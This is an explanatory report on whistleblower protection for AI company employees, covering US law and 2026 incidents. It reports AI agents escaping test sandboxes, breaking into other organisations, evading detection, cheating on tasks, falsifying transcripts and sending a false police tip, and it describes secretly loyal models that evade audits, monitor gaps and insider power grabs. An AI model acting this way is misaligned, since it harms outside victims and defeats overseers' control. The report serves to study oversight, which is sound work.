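# Whistleblower protection for employees of AI companies

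## What whistleblower protection is

Whistleblower protection is the set of laws, contract terms and company rules that forbid an employer to punish a worker for reporting wrongdoing or danger. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who makes such a report to someone able to act on it. Lawyers use the term "protected disclosure" for a report that the law forbids an employer to punish. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content, who receives it and whether the whistleblower reasonably believes it. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or another penalty imposed because of the report.

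Suppose an engineer at an AI company is running the final tests on a model due for release in ten days. The engineer finds that when the model has reason to think nobody is logging its actions, it copies passwords it was instructed not to touch. A manager thanks the engineer, marks the finding as resolved and keeps the release date. The engineer can now drop the matter, write to the board, contact a state attorney general or a member of Congress, or call a journalist. The law treats these choices very differently, and few engineers would know which ones they could make without risking their job.

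Lawmakers protect whistleblowers mainly because they know things that outsiders do not. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress learned that employees who tried to report misconduct had faced retaliation, and that Enron's outside lawyers had advised the company that the law generally did not forbid this. A Supreme Court opinion, available on Justia, recounts this history, including Congress's finding that employees are often "the only firsthand witnesses to the fraud". *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites an estimate that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures are only a loose guide to how well whistleblowing would expose dangerous AI, because fraud has a settled legal definition and usually leaves a paper trail.

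### Two things an insider might have to report

A hidden safety failure is dangerous model behaviour, a security lapse or a broken safety commitment that the company knows about, or could know about, and has not disclosed. The engineer's passwords are one example. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a real incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If an employee had seen beforehand that the containment was too weak, and the company had not disclosed it, that weakness would have been a hidden safety failure.

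An insider power grab is an attempt by people within an AI company to use their position or the company's AI to gain illegitimate control over the company, a government or the public. For example, a chief executive might have two trusted researchers train the company's model to favour the executive's interests whenever it can do so unnoticed, then sell the model to government departments. The model's hidden disposition is called a secret loyalty. Because the model is doing what its trainers wanted, a safety test designed to catch accidental faults may miss it. Whistleblower law developed around fraud and physical hazards, and it is far from clear that it covers conduct like this.

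### Five questions for any protection regime

Anyone who writes a whistleblower law, or a company policy modeled on one, has to answer the same five questions. The US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises on whistleblowing, and its *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* shows how much federal statutes differ on each question.

- Whom does it protect? Current and former employees are the usual core. Some laws add applicants, interns and volunteers, while others give less to employees on probation.
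- What may they report? A statute normally names categories of misconduct, such as abuse of authority or contract fraud, and a report outside the categories earns nothing.
- To whom may they report it? Some laws protect only reports to particular recipients, such as Congress or an inspector general. Others also protect public statements.
- Which penalties does it forbid? Dismissal is almost always on the list, but a law may cover only suspensions above a certain length. Few laws reach an internal investigation that an employer opens to discredit someone, or a defamation suit.
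- What remedy does it give? Reinstatement, back pay and legal fees are common. The time limit for a claim runs from 30 days under one federal law to three years under another, and the standard of proof varies too.

An unfavorable answer to one of the five questions can leave a whistleblower unprotected, even if the other four answers are favorable. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act, for instance, prohibits retaliation but gives the whistleblower no means of seeking relief. The engineer in the example could belong to a protected group and report a listed danger, but still have no claim because the report went to the journalist instead of the attorney general.

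### At-will employment

American workers need special protection because they are ordinarily employed at will, which means that either side may end the job at any time, for any legal reason or none. The National Conference of State Legislatures notes that every state except Montana presumes this arrangement, and that most other countries require employers to show cause for dismissal. At-will employment also lets an employer cut pay or benefits without notice. California, where most companies that build frontier models have their headquarters, applies the rule to any job with no specified term (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024).

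A whistleblower law therefore works as an exception. It adds one item to the list of illegal reasons for dismissal and protects only employees whose case meets its terms. The federal government's *Termination guidance for employers* names retaliation for reporting "illegal or unsafe workplace practices" as an unlawful ground for dismissal, which makes the exception sound more general than it is. Courts in many states have also made their own exception for dismissals that offend "public policy", and reporting a crime often qualifies. But most of these states look only to policies already written into constitutions and statutes. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that even a whistleblower with a lawyer often cannot predict how a court will apply the doctrine, which an employee needs to know before deciding whether to speak.

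### Two contract terms that keep people quiet

A company can also use contracts to keep people silent. A non-disclosure agreement forbids someone from revealing confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it reveals nothing confidential.

After leaving the company, the engineer might publish an article arguing that the release was reckless, using only test results the company has already published. That article would breach a non-disparagement clause but not a non-disclosure agreement. If the engineer instead gives unpublished test logs to a regulator without criticizing the company, the relevant restriction is the non-disclosure agreement.

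Companies could hardly share research internally without confidentiality clauses. Non-disparagement clauses protect a company's reputation, which is a weaker justification when the subject is public safety. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements combined the two and put at risk departing employees' vested equity, the shares or share-like units they had already earned. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy, so a judge might well refuse to enforce either clause against a genuine whistleblower. But LawAI argues that a contract can deter people even when it would fail in court, because the person who signed it has to risk a lawsuit to find out whether it is enforceable.

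### What general federal law covers

No single federal statute protects all private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. Congress has legislated one industry at a time. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces these protections from nuclear energy in 1978 through federal employees in 1989 and airlines in 2000 to Wall Street in 2010. The technology industry has no such statute, though a bill before Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would give AI workers one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees, while private companies build most of the models. AI employees must therefore rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and three of these laws matter most.

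The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud or violations of securities rules. It also covers employees of subsidiaries whose accounts the parent company consolidates, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's page *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*.

The Dodd-Frank Act protects employees from retaliation for reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), employees must report to the agency in writing before the retaliation happens, so someone who has told only a manager has no claim under the act.

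Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects employees who complain about hazards to people at work. According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act*, employees with safety duties keep this protection when they raise concerns as part of their job.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley (2002) | Dodd-Frank (2010) | Workplace safety, section 11(c) (1970) |
|---|---|---|---|
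| Whom it protects | Employees of publicly traded companies | Employees who have already reported to the SEC in writing | Almost all private-sector employees |
| What they may report | Mail, wire, bank and securities fraud; breaches of SEC rules; fraud against shareholders | Possible violations of securities law | Health and safety hazards at work |
| To whom | Federal agencies, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator | The SEC | OSHA, other public agencies or management |
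| Penalties it forbids | Dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, harassment and other discrimination at work | Much the same | Dismissal or any other discrimination |
| Remedy | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, legal costs; 180 days to complain | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees, through a suit in federal court | 30 days to complain; the Labor Department, not the employee, sues |

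Whether an employee is protected can depend on which company they work for. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The listing brought its staff under Sarbanes-Oxley. In June, ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed only preliminary, confidential paperwork. Such a filing does not by itself bring a company under the act.

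Even if the company is publicly traded, Sarbanes-Oxley protects only reports about fraud and violations of securities rules. It may apply if the engineer reasonably believes that the company lied to investors about its test results, but probably not if the model is dangerous and the company told investors nothing false. Section 11(c) does not cover the engineer's report because a model that steals passwords threatens customers and the public, not the people in the office. The executive with the secretly loyal model might be defrauding shareholders, but if they fully support the executive, none of the three statutes clearly applies.

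### Dangerous but not illegal

Most American whistleblower laws require the employee to point to a breach of some law. This works tolerably well in banking, where rules cover most of what can go wrong, but AI has far fewer rules. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. A routine evaluation shows that a new model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that defeats its safeguards), will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, publicly misdescribes the results, and releases the model.

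Bullock and Arnold call the illegality of the company's conduct "at the very least highly uncertain", though they think an enterprising prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, because some American criminal statutes are very broad. An employee who told a government agency in confidence might have no recourse if the company then fired them. The law is also slow to catch up with new technology. Napster launched its music-sharing service in 1999, when no one knew for certain whether it was legal. By the time courts had decided, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not settle their status until 2005.

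The usual proposal is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. Federal employees already have this protection, and railway workers have a similar one for reporting hazardous conditions. California's SB 53 protects reports of some such dangers at AI companies, but sets a much higher threshold.

Employers can fairly object that without a legal rule as the standard, any disagreement over whether a model is ready for release might become a protected disclosure. The words "substantial" and "specific" partly address this objection, but Bullock and Arnold expect that reports about highly speculative future harms would probably stay unprotected. The engineer with logs of stolen passwords should qualify for protection, while a colleague who fears what next year's model will be able to do may well not. Fears of that kind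 make up a large part of the concerns of people who work on AI safety.

### What is different about AI companies

Few people outside AI companies understand their systems. The people who trained a new model may be the only ones able to spot a dangerous tendency in it, unlike a missing guard rail, which a factory inspector can recognise. Ganz and Koch conclude that employees are much better placed than any regulator to detect the risks. A report can therefore also fail if the agency that receives it has nobody who can assess it.

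AI companies pay their employees largely in equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000. Whistleblower statutes provide for back pay but do not explicitly mention shares. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let an employee recover lost equity, but this uncertainty leaves a risk for employees with several years' worth at stake.

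Some secrecy is justified. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, simply by hiring someone with access to them. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. As a partial compromise, federal trade-secret law has since 2016 given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover an engineer who discloses trade secrets to report a dangerous model that their company released lawfully.

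Much safety work is voluntary. Bullock and Arnold observed in 2025 that the United States mostly did not require pre-release testing or outside audits. SB 53 has since turned some company promises into legal duties, but an employee who reports a broken promise that is not legally binding may not be reporting anything unlawful. Some of the people who test models are volunteers, and many statutes protect only employees. Paid safety staff face a different problem, because the company hired them to find danger. State laws do not consistently protect duty speech, meaning statements that a worker makes as part of the job. Where duty speech is unprotected, an employer can argue that a tester who reported a dangerous model was only doing routine work and so made no protected disclosure.

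## Who notices a hidden safety failure first

A series of incidents in 2026 only partly supports the usual argument for protecting AI whistleblowers, which is that employees see danger before anyone else does. Staff or their monitoring tools often had the earliest evidence, but sometimes an outsider worked out what had happened. According to the accounts published so far, none of the incidents below came to light because an employee reported it to an outside authority.

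### Noticing, understanding and telling

An outsider can act on a hidden safety failure only after someone notices that a model did something odd, understands that it matters and tells a person outside the company. Weeks can pass between these steps, and different people may take them. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how long the gaps can be.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store during training runs in May. By 26 May, some had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board and saw instances of the forbidden internet access.

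On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert followed an outage on 4 July, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the software store. OpenAI took the store offline, applied fixes and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

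Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. After a further alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July that its agents were involved.

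OpenAI's staff noticed the event first, but Hugging Face was the first to tell the public. Neither company understood all of it until they compared evidence. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

A whistleblower could have done the most good in late May or late June. But an employee who went to a regulator in May could have reported only some unauthorised internet use, with no victim and no damage. Early warnings tend to look like this, and a law that protects only reports of serious danger may not cover them.

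### Incidents from 2026

In a second case, a different group of OpenAI's agents took over a public German-language wiki for programmers, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters investigation by Seetharaman and Satter published on 4 September. Starting in May, the agents left one another notes there on how to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. The site's moderator began deleting their pages in June, so someone outside OpenAI had noticed by then, but there is no sign that the moderator knew whose agents they were.

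Two independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. They counted more than 15,000 edits and connected them to OpenAI through the agents' usernames, the cloud servers the edits came from and repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees after the episode. The researchers could not tell from the wiki how long OpenAI had known. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the activity weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false and said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used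 a German wiki website*, OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after the Reuters story appeared.

More cases followed within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found more websites where agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had acted without authorisation. Later in September, newspapers reported incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and US government agency websites. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cites these cases as evidence that OpenAI discloses too little. The article is an opinion piece by whistleblower advocates, but its timeline of the Hugging Face and wiki cases matches the other accounts.

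After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs for signs that its models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. PBS reported that the search uncovered intrusions into three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January. The original search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found only in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Apparently, nobody at Anthropic knew for up to seven months that its model had broken into another organisation's systems, because nobody had looked for it.

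In October, Anthropic published further cases, which it considers much less severe, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some of them, its model Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

On 18 July, a small Claude model that had been asked to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes them calling the delay "unacceptable".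 *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website in May and August.

A government evaluator handled the remaining incident in the table. On 28 July, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged unusual data leaving a system where the institute was testing several companies' models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by an Anthropic model. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to push for its approval. The project's maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and published an account a week later.

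The waiting times below run from the start of the conduct to the first public account, except where the table gives another date.

| Incident | Who noticed, and when | How long outsiders waited | Who told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | An OpenAI team saw warning signs around 26 May; Hugging Face had found the break-in by 16 July | 5 days for the break-in, 10 days for OpenAI's part in it; 8 weeks from the warning signs | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
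| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki, from May | The site's moderator was deleting pages in June; researchers identified the agents in late August | 3 to 4 months | Independent researchers and Reuters |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic, in a search of its records in July | Up to 4 months | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model enters a fourth organisation's systems, January | Anthropic, in August | About 8 months | Anthropic |
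| Agents in an AISI test target real people and organisations, 25–28 July | AISI's security monitoring on 28 July; a software maintainer also caught the malicious code | 10 days | AISI |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip, 18 July | The tip was marked as spam; Anthropic had identified it by 7 October | 81 days for the police | Anthropic |
| Anthropic agents file visa forms, May and August | Anthropic, by October | Up to 5 months | Anthropic |

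The public learned of failures sooner when someone other than the developer held the evidence and could interpret it. Hugging Face and AISI both had security staff, and the public heard from them within ten days. The wiki's moderator also had evidence, but specialists had to identify it as the work of an AI company's agents. In the other cases, only the developer had the full record, and outsiders waited months.

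Nobody can tell from these cases whether employees would have spoken sooner with better protection. Perhaps they did not know, or trusted the company to disclose, or were afraid. Fear is at least plausible. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, one of whom says he was told it was because of how he had communicated with an outside evaluator, though the company has denied that the dismissals had anything to do with speaking out.

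### What each observer can see

Employees have the widest view because they can read a model's logs before release, know what tests the company ran and skipped, and hear how managers respond. But the group with access can be very small. OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. If one of them had reported it anonymously, managers could have guessed who it was.

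No employee can read everything, either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Familiarity is also a problem for people who run cyber evaluations, because they expect models to attack things. The responders in June saw activity that might have alarmed an outsider and linked it to a test.

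Automated monitors can handle this volume, and they are often the first to notice. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's classifier, a program that sorts model actions into acceptable and suspicious. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But a monitor helps only where a company runs it. OpenAI concluded that its product safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but it had not been running them in the evaluations. At AISI, general security monitoring raised the alert after the agent had already acted on the open internet.

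Models can also interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Monitors send their alerts to someone inside the company, so even as monitoring improves and employees detect fewer failures themselves, they will still have to judge what an alert means and whether management's response is good enough. The alert also leaves a dated record, which could help a whistleblower show that the company knew.

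Outside evaluators vary a great deal in what they can see. METR's inquiry began more than two weeks after the break-in, when OpenAI invited two METR staff and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, onto its premises for what became six days. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training. It also did not cover OpenAI's handling of the affair, which is what a whistleblower might want to report. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and, because these were so long, had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

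OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said it had noted in the text any omission important to its conclusions. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It admitted it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings. Companies had even more control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), because any of the four participants could have withdrawn without the public being told.

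AISI was in a much stronger position because it ran the tests itself and kept the logs. It could stop the agents, examine the runs and publish. The developer had to catch up, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared almost three months after the alert. Still, an institute like AISI sees a model only in its own tests, not in training, and it cannot see what a company decides after an internal warning.

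Victims can't notice a failure until it leaves the company and affects them, and many don't notice it even then. Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its servers, but the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their website's records for almost three months without knowing that it was there or that a machine had written it.

Journalists depend on other people's evidence. For the wiki story, Reuters relied on the researchers to establish what the agents had done and on people familiar with the matter to establish what OpenAI knew. Researchers who search the web can find only agents that leave public traces.

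Regulators were generally the last to find out. The US government learned of Anthropic's cases from Anthropic, and the White House responded by telling AI companies to report such incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). In Europe, after the wiki story, members of the European Parliament urged the EU's AI Office to use its own powers instead of waiting for companies to report themselves (Benton, 2026). A duty to report helps only if the company has understood what it saw and obeys.

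### Evidence from corporate fraud

Fraud researchers have long studied who detects misconduct. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits against companies with at least $750 million in assets, removed the suits likely to be frivolous, and read press reports and legal documents to establish who first revealed each fraud.

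Employees revealed 17% of the frauds that companies had not revealed themselves. Journalists and industry regulators each revealed 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Auditors and the Commission, whose job was to find fraud, each revealed less of it than employees or journalists did. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. Health care workers may also have better evidence, but the gap suggests that many employees elsewhere knew something and didn't report it.

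The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, uses a different method in its *Report to the Nations*, asking its members about the largest fraud they have recently investigated. The 2024 edition covers 1,921 cases from 138 countries and territories, most of them thefts and other frauds against the employer. Tips exposed 43% of these cases, while internal audit exposed 14%. Just over half of the tips came from employees, and much of the rest came from customers and suppliers, so employee tips exposed roughly 22% of all cases. The 40% estimate that Ganz and Koch cite is close to the association's figure for tips from all sources, so it should not be read as the share that employees expose.

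Both studies count only people who reported fraud, so they miss those who noticed it and stayed silent, as well as every fraud that remained hidden. A later paper by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), estimates that only about a third of corporate fraud normally comes to light. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, all its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. The paper bases its estimate on a comparison of how much fraud emerged at these companies and at others.

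### What carries over to AI

In both the fraud studies and the AI incidents, many different kinds of people detected the problems. Employees were important, but so were people with no formal role, such as journalists, customers and volunteers who maintain software. Relying on employees alone would be a mistake, and so would assuming that auditors and regulators make them unnecessary.

The percentages do not carry over to AI companies. Listed companies must publish accounts that outside auditors check, and investors who bet against a company's shares can profit by exposing it. No checks as well established exist for the inner workings of an AI company, which suggests that employees should detect a larger share of problems there. But a fraudster knows about the fraud and hides it, whereas the staff in several of the 2026 incidents failed to see what their models were doing and so could not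 have reported it.

An AI safety failure can also unfold much faster than a fraud. The median fraud in the association's 2024 report lasted a year before anyone detected it, which gives an employee months to collect evidence and find a lawyer. At Hugging Face, agents went from controlling a single process to wide control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A report to a regulator would not have stopped that, but it could have addressed the weak containment and the decision to let the evaluations continue, both of which lasted for weeks.

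The bias from concealed cases is probably worse for AI. Each incident in the table reached systems outside the developer's control, and most are known only because the developer chose to publish them. If a company hides a bad test result or quietly drops a safety commitment, there may be no evidence of it outside the company. The table therefore makes outsiders look more useful than they are. It also leaves out every problem that an employee raised and a manager promptly fixed, so it cannot show how often whistleblowing is needed.

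The original argument about employees is much stronger for failures that stay inside the company. In the earlier example of the engineer whose model copied passwords, Hugging Face would have nothing to detect, and Von Arx and Byrd would find nothing on the web. An automated monitor might raise an alert, but it would go to the manager who has already marked the finding as resolved. Until the model is released, only the engineer and a few colleagues could tell anyone outside.

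## Who would notice an insider power grab

Unlike most hidden safety failures, which begin as accidents, an insider power grab is deliberate, so the people behind it choose who works on it and may also control the records. Nobody has documented one at an AI company, so no past cases show who noticed first. The evidence is limited to arguments about how a power grab might work, experiments on small models, companies' own figures on how much work they give to AI, and one well-documented dispute over a chief executive's honesty.

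### Three routes to power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that nobody can carry out a coup alone. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the ministries running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt collapses. If AI systems could do the same work, a small group could carry out a coup with far fewer helpers.

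The paper describes three ways insiders could seize power. Leaders could build secret loyalties into models that governments and other companies then rely on. They could keep exclusive access to the strongest systems, which would let them plan, persuade or hack with abilities nobody else has. Or they could use obedient AI to replace the people whose cooperation they once needed.

A plotter could combine these methods. The chief executive in the earlier example needed two trusted researchers to give the company's model a secret loyalty. With exclusive access to a model that can do research, the executive might need only one, or none. The methods would also serve smaller aims than a coup, such as escaping the board's control.

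### Secret loyalties and training data

To give a model a secret loyalty, someone has to write or generate examples of the behaviour, add them to the training data and run the training. Each step can leave a record, such as the name of the account that added a file, computing time not tied to any approved project, or a late change to the version due for release. Data engineers and the people who manage training runs are the most likely to see these records, so they are much better placed to notice a secret loyalty than the people who test the finished model.

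Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first models with narrow secret loyalties in order to see whether auditors could find them. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to help a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations meant to trigger it, in at most 1 in 40 similar conversations without the trigger, and in at most 1 in 100 about a different politician.

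The researchers then audited the models themselves, with varying amounts of knowledge. They questioned the models directly, wrote the start of an answer for the model to complete, and used an automated auditing program to hold longer conversations. None of these methods exposed the loyalty unless the auditor knew which politician the loyalty was to. Knowing only what triggered the behaviour did not help. With the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models, but some other techniques still found nothing.

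Reading the training data worked better. A second AI model rated 100 random samples from each dataset for how concerning they looked. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven top-rated samples were harmful. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three top-rated samples was. These numbers are tiny, but a single suspicious example can be enough to start an investigation, provided the person who receives the alert is not part of the plan.

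An employee who can name the beneficiary would therefore give auditors information they could not easily discover. But the name may not be enough to establish that a model is secretly loyal. Even when the automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, one model with no secret loyalty gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations. The researchers had to repeat the audit with other politicians' names and compare the results to get a usable answer. If a whistleblower reports a suspicion without the trigger, or without access to the training data, an honest investigation might find nothing.

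The experiment is limited because its models are small by current standards and the researchers did not examine their internal workings, a method that has exposed simpler planted behaviours in other studies. A capable attacker might also disguise the training data so that each example looks harmless. However, teaching a model to produce a fixed phrase on a fixed cue took fewer than 1,000 examples, while teaching it the loyalty took about 60,000. If that pattern holds for larger models, a more flexible loyalty would leave more evidence for witnesses to find.

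### Exclusive access and computing records

AI companies routinely use models internally before releasing them, and have good commercial reasons to keep some unreleased. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automating scarce expertise, including AI research itself, is too valuable for companies to pass up. A few people may therefore have abilities nobody else has, whatever their motives. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that such a build-up of power could be "virtually impossible to detect from the outside". This is a judgement unsupported by measurements, but it is hard to see what evidence an outsider could examine.

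A company may also restrict access for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. A short access list is therefore weak evidence of a power grab. Exceptions to the usual controls are stronger evidence, such as an executive's account with monitoring switched off or a copy of a model without its safeguards that no research team requested. The security engineer who has to set up such an exception may be the only witness to it.

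Computing records could help someone notice an insider power grab, but only if they show use by project and model. In the week after OpenAI imposed the restrictions, the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59%. Researchers used other models instead, which offset about 85% of the fall, so the total hardly changed. Anyone who watched only the total would have missed a large shift. A secret project could go unnoticed in the same way if it took its computing power from other projects.

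### Replacing people who could refuse

Someone seizing power inside a company would have to replace the engineer who builds a feature, the security officer who approves access and the lawyer who signs off on a contract, much as a coup leader would have to replace soldiers and officials. Any of these employees can refuse, or later describe what happened. *AI Behind Closed Doors* points out that an AI workforce has no bargaining power, at least for now, and that a company run largely by AI could make decisions faster than regulators can follow.

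Replacing people who could block a power grab leaves traces in organisation charts and permission settings. A company might abolish a team whose approval a project used to need, or transfer the power to release a model from three people to one executive and a set of AI agents. Managers, human resources staff and lawyers would see such changes. But companies in every industry are cutting approval steps and automating jobs, so hardly anyone would think to report them.

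### What different insiders see

The table shows where the evidence would probably be. Its entries are inferred from how AI companies work, because there are no real cases.

| Route | Likely traces | Who would see them | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty | Strange training examples; an unexplained training run; a late change to the released version | Data engineers, training staff, release managers | A confidential customer project or a bug fix |
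| Exclusive access | Accounts exempt from monitoring; computing power moved between projects | Security and infrastructure engineers, finance staff | Protection against theft or misuse |
| Replacing people | Approval steps removed; permissions moved from staff to AI agents; objectors leaving | Managers, human resources, lawyers | Cost cutting |
| Any of these | Instructions to keep something off the record; vague or missing board papers | Executives, lawyers, directors | Commercial secrecy |

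Engineers tend to see how something works without learning what it is for. They can read the training examples and check which account added them, but may know nothing about the government contract the company wants the model for. Executives hear what the chief executive wants and how the explanation changes from one meeting to the next, but few of them inspect a dataset.

Lawyers see contracts, changes to voting rights and requests for unusual secrecy, and they are trained to notice when an instruction is improper. But they owe the company confidentiality, which makes them reluctant witnesses. Directors can demand answers and dismiss a chief executive, which none of the others can do, though they meet only occasionally and read papers that the chief executive's staff prepare.

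Suppose the chief executive sells a secretly loyal model to a ministry. An engineer sees a training run labelled as customisation for a client. A lawyer drafts a contract that forbids the ministry from testing the model independently. A director reads one line about a new public-sector deal. Each has little to report alone, but their combined accounts would be good grounds for an investigation. Someone independent of the chief executive would have to receive at least two of these accounts and recognise that they concern the same project.

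### Doubts about employees as witnesses

As with hidden safety failures, hardly anyone but employees could notice a power grab before the model leaves the company. Even employees might not notice if they are outside the plot.

The internal access restrictions that protect model weights from spies and competitors would also keep a plotter's project hidden from engineers who might report it. The plotter could also choose staff for their loyalty, or rely on their fear that a scandal would reduce the value of their shares.

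A power grab can also look like ordinary ambition. Chief executives typically want a stronger position, friendly relations with governments and fewer people who can veto their decisions. An employee who reports such behavior as a power grab will usually be wrong, and the accusation can ruin an innocent person. Companies can therefore reasonably ask for evidence of deception, broken approval rules or a model that behaves differently from its description, although a careful plotter would work hardest to hide these signs.

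### Work that people no longer witness

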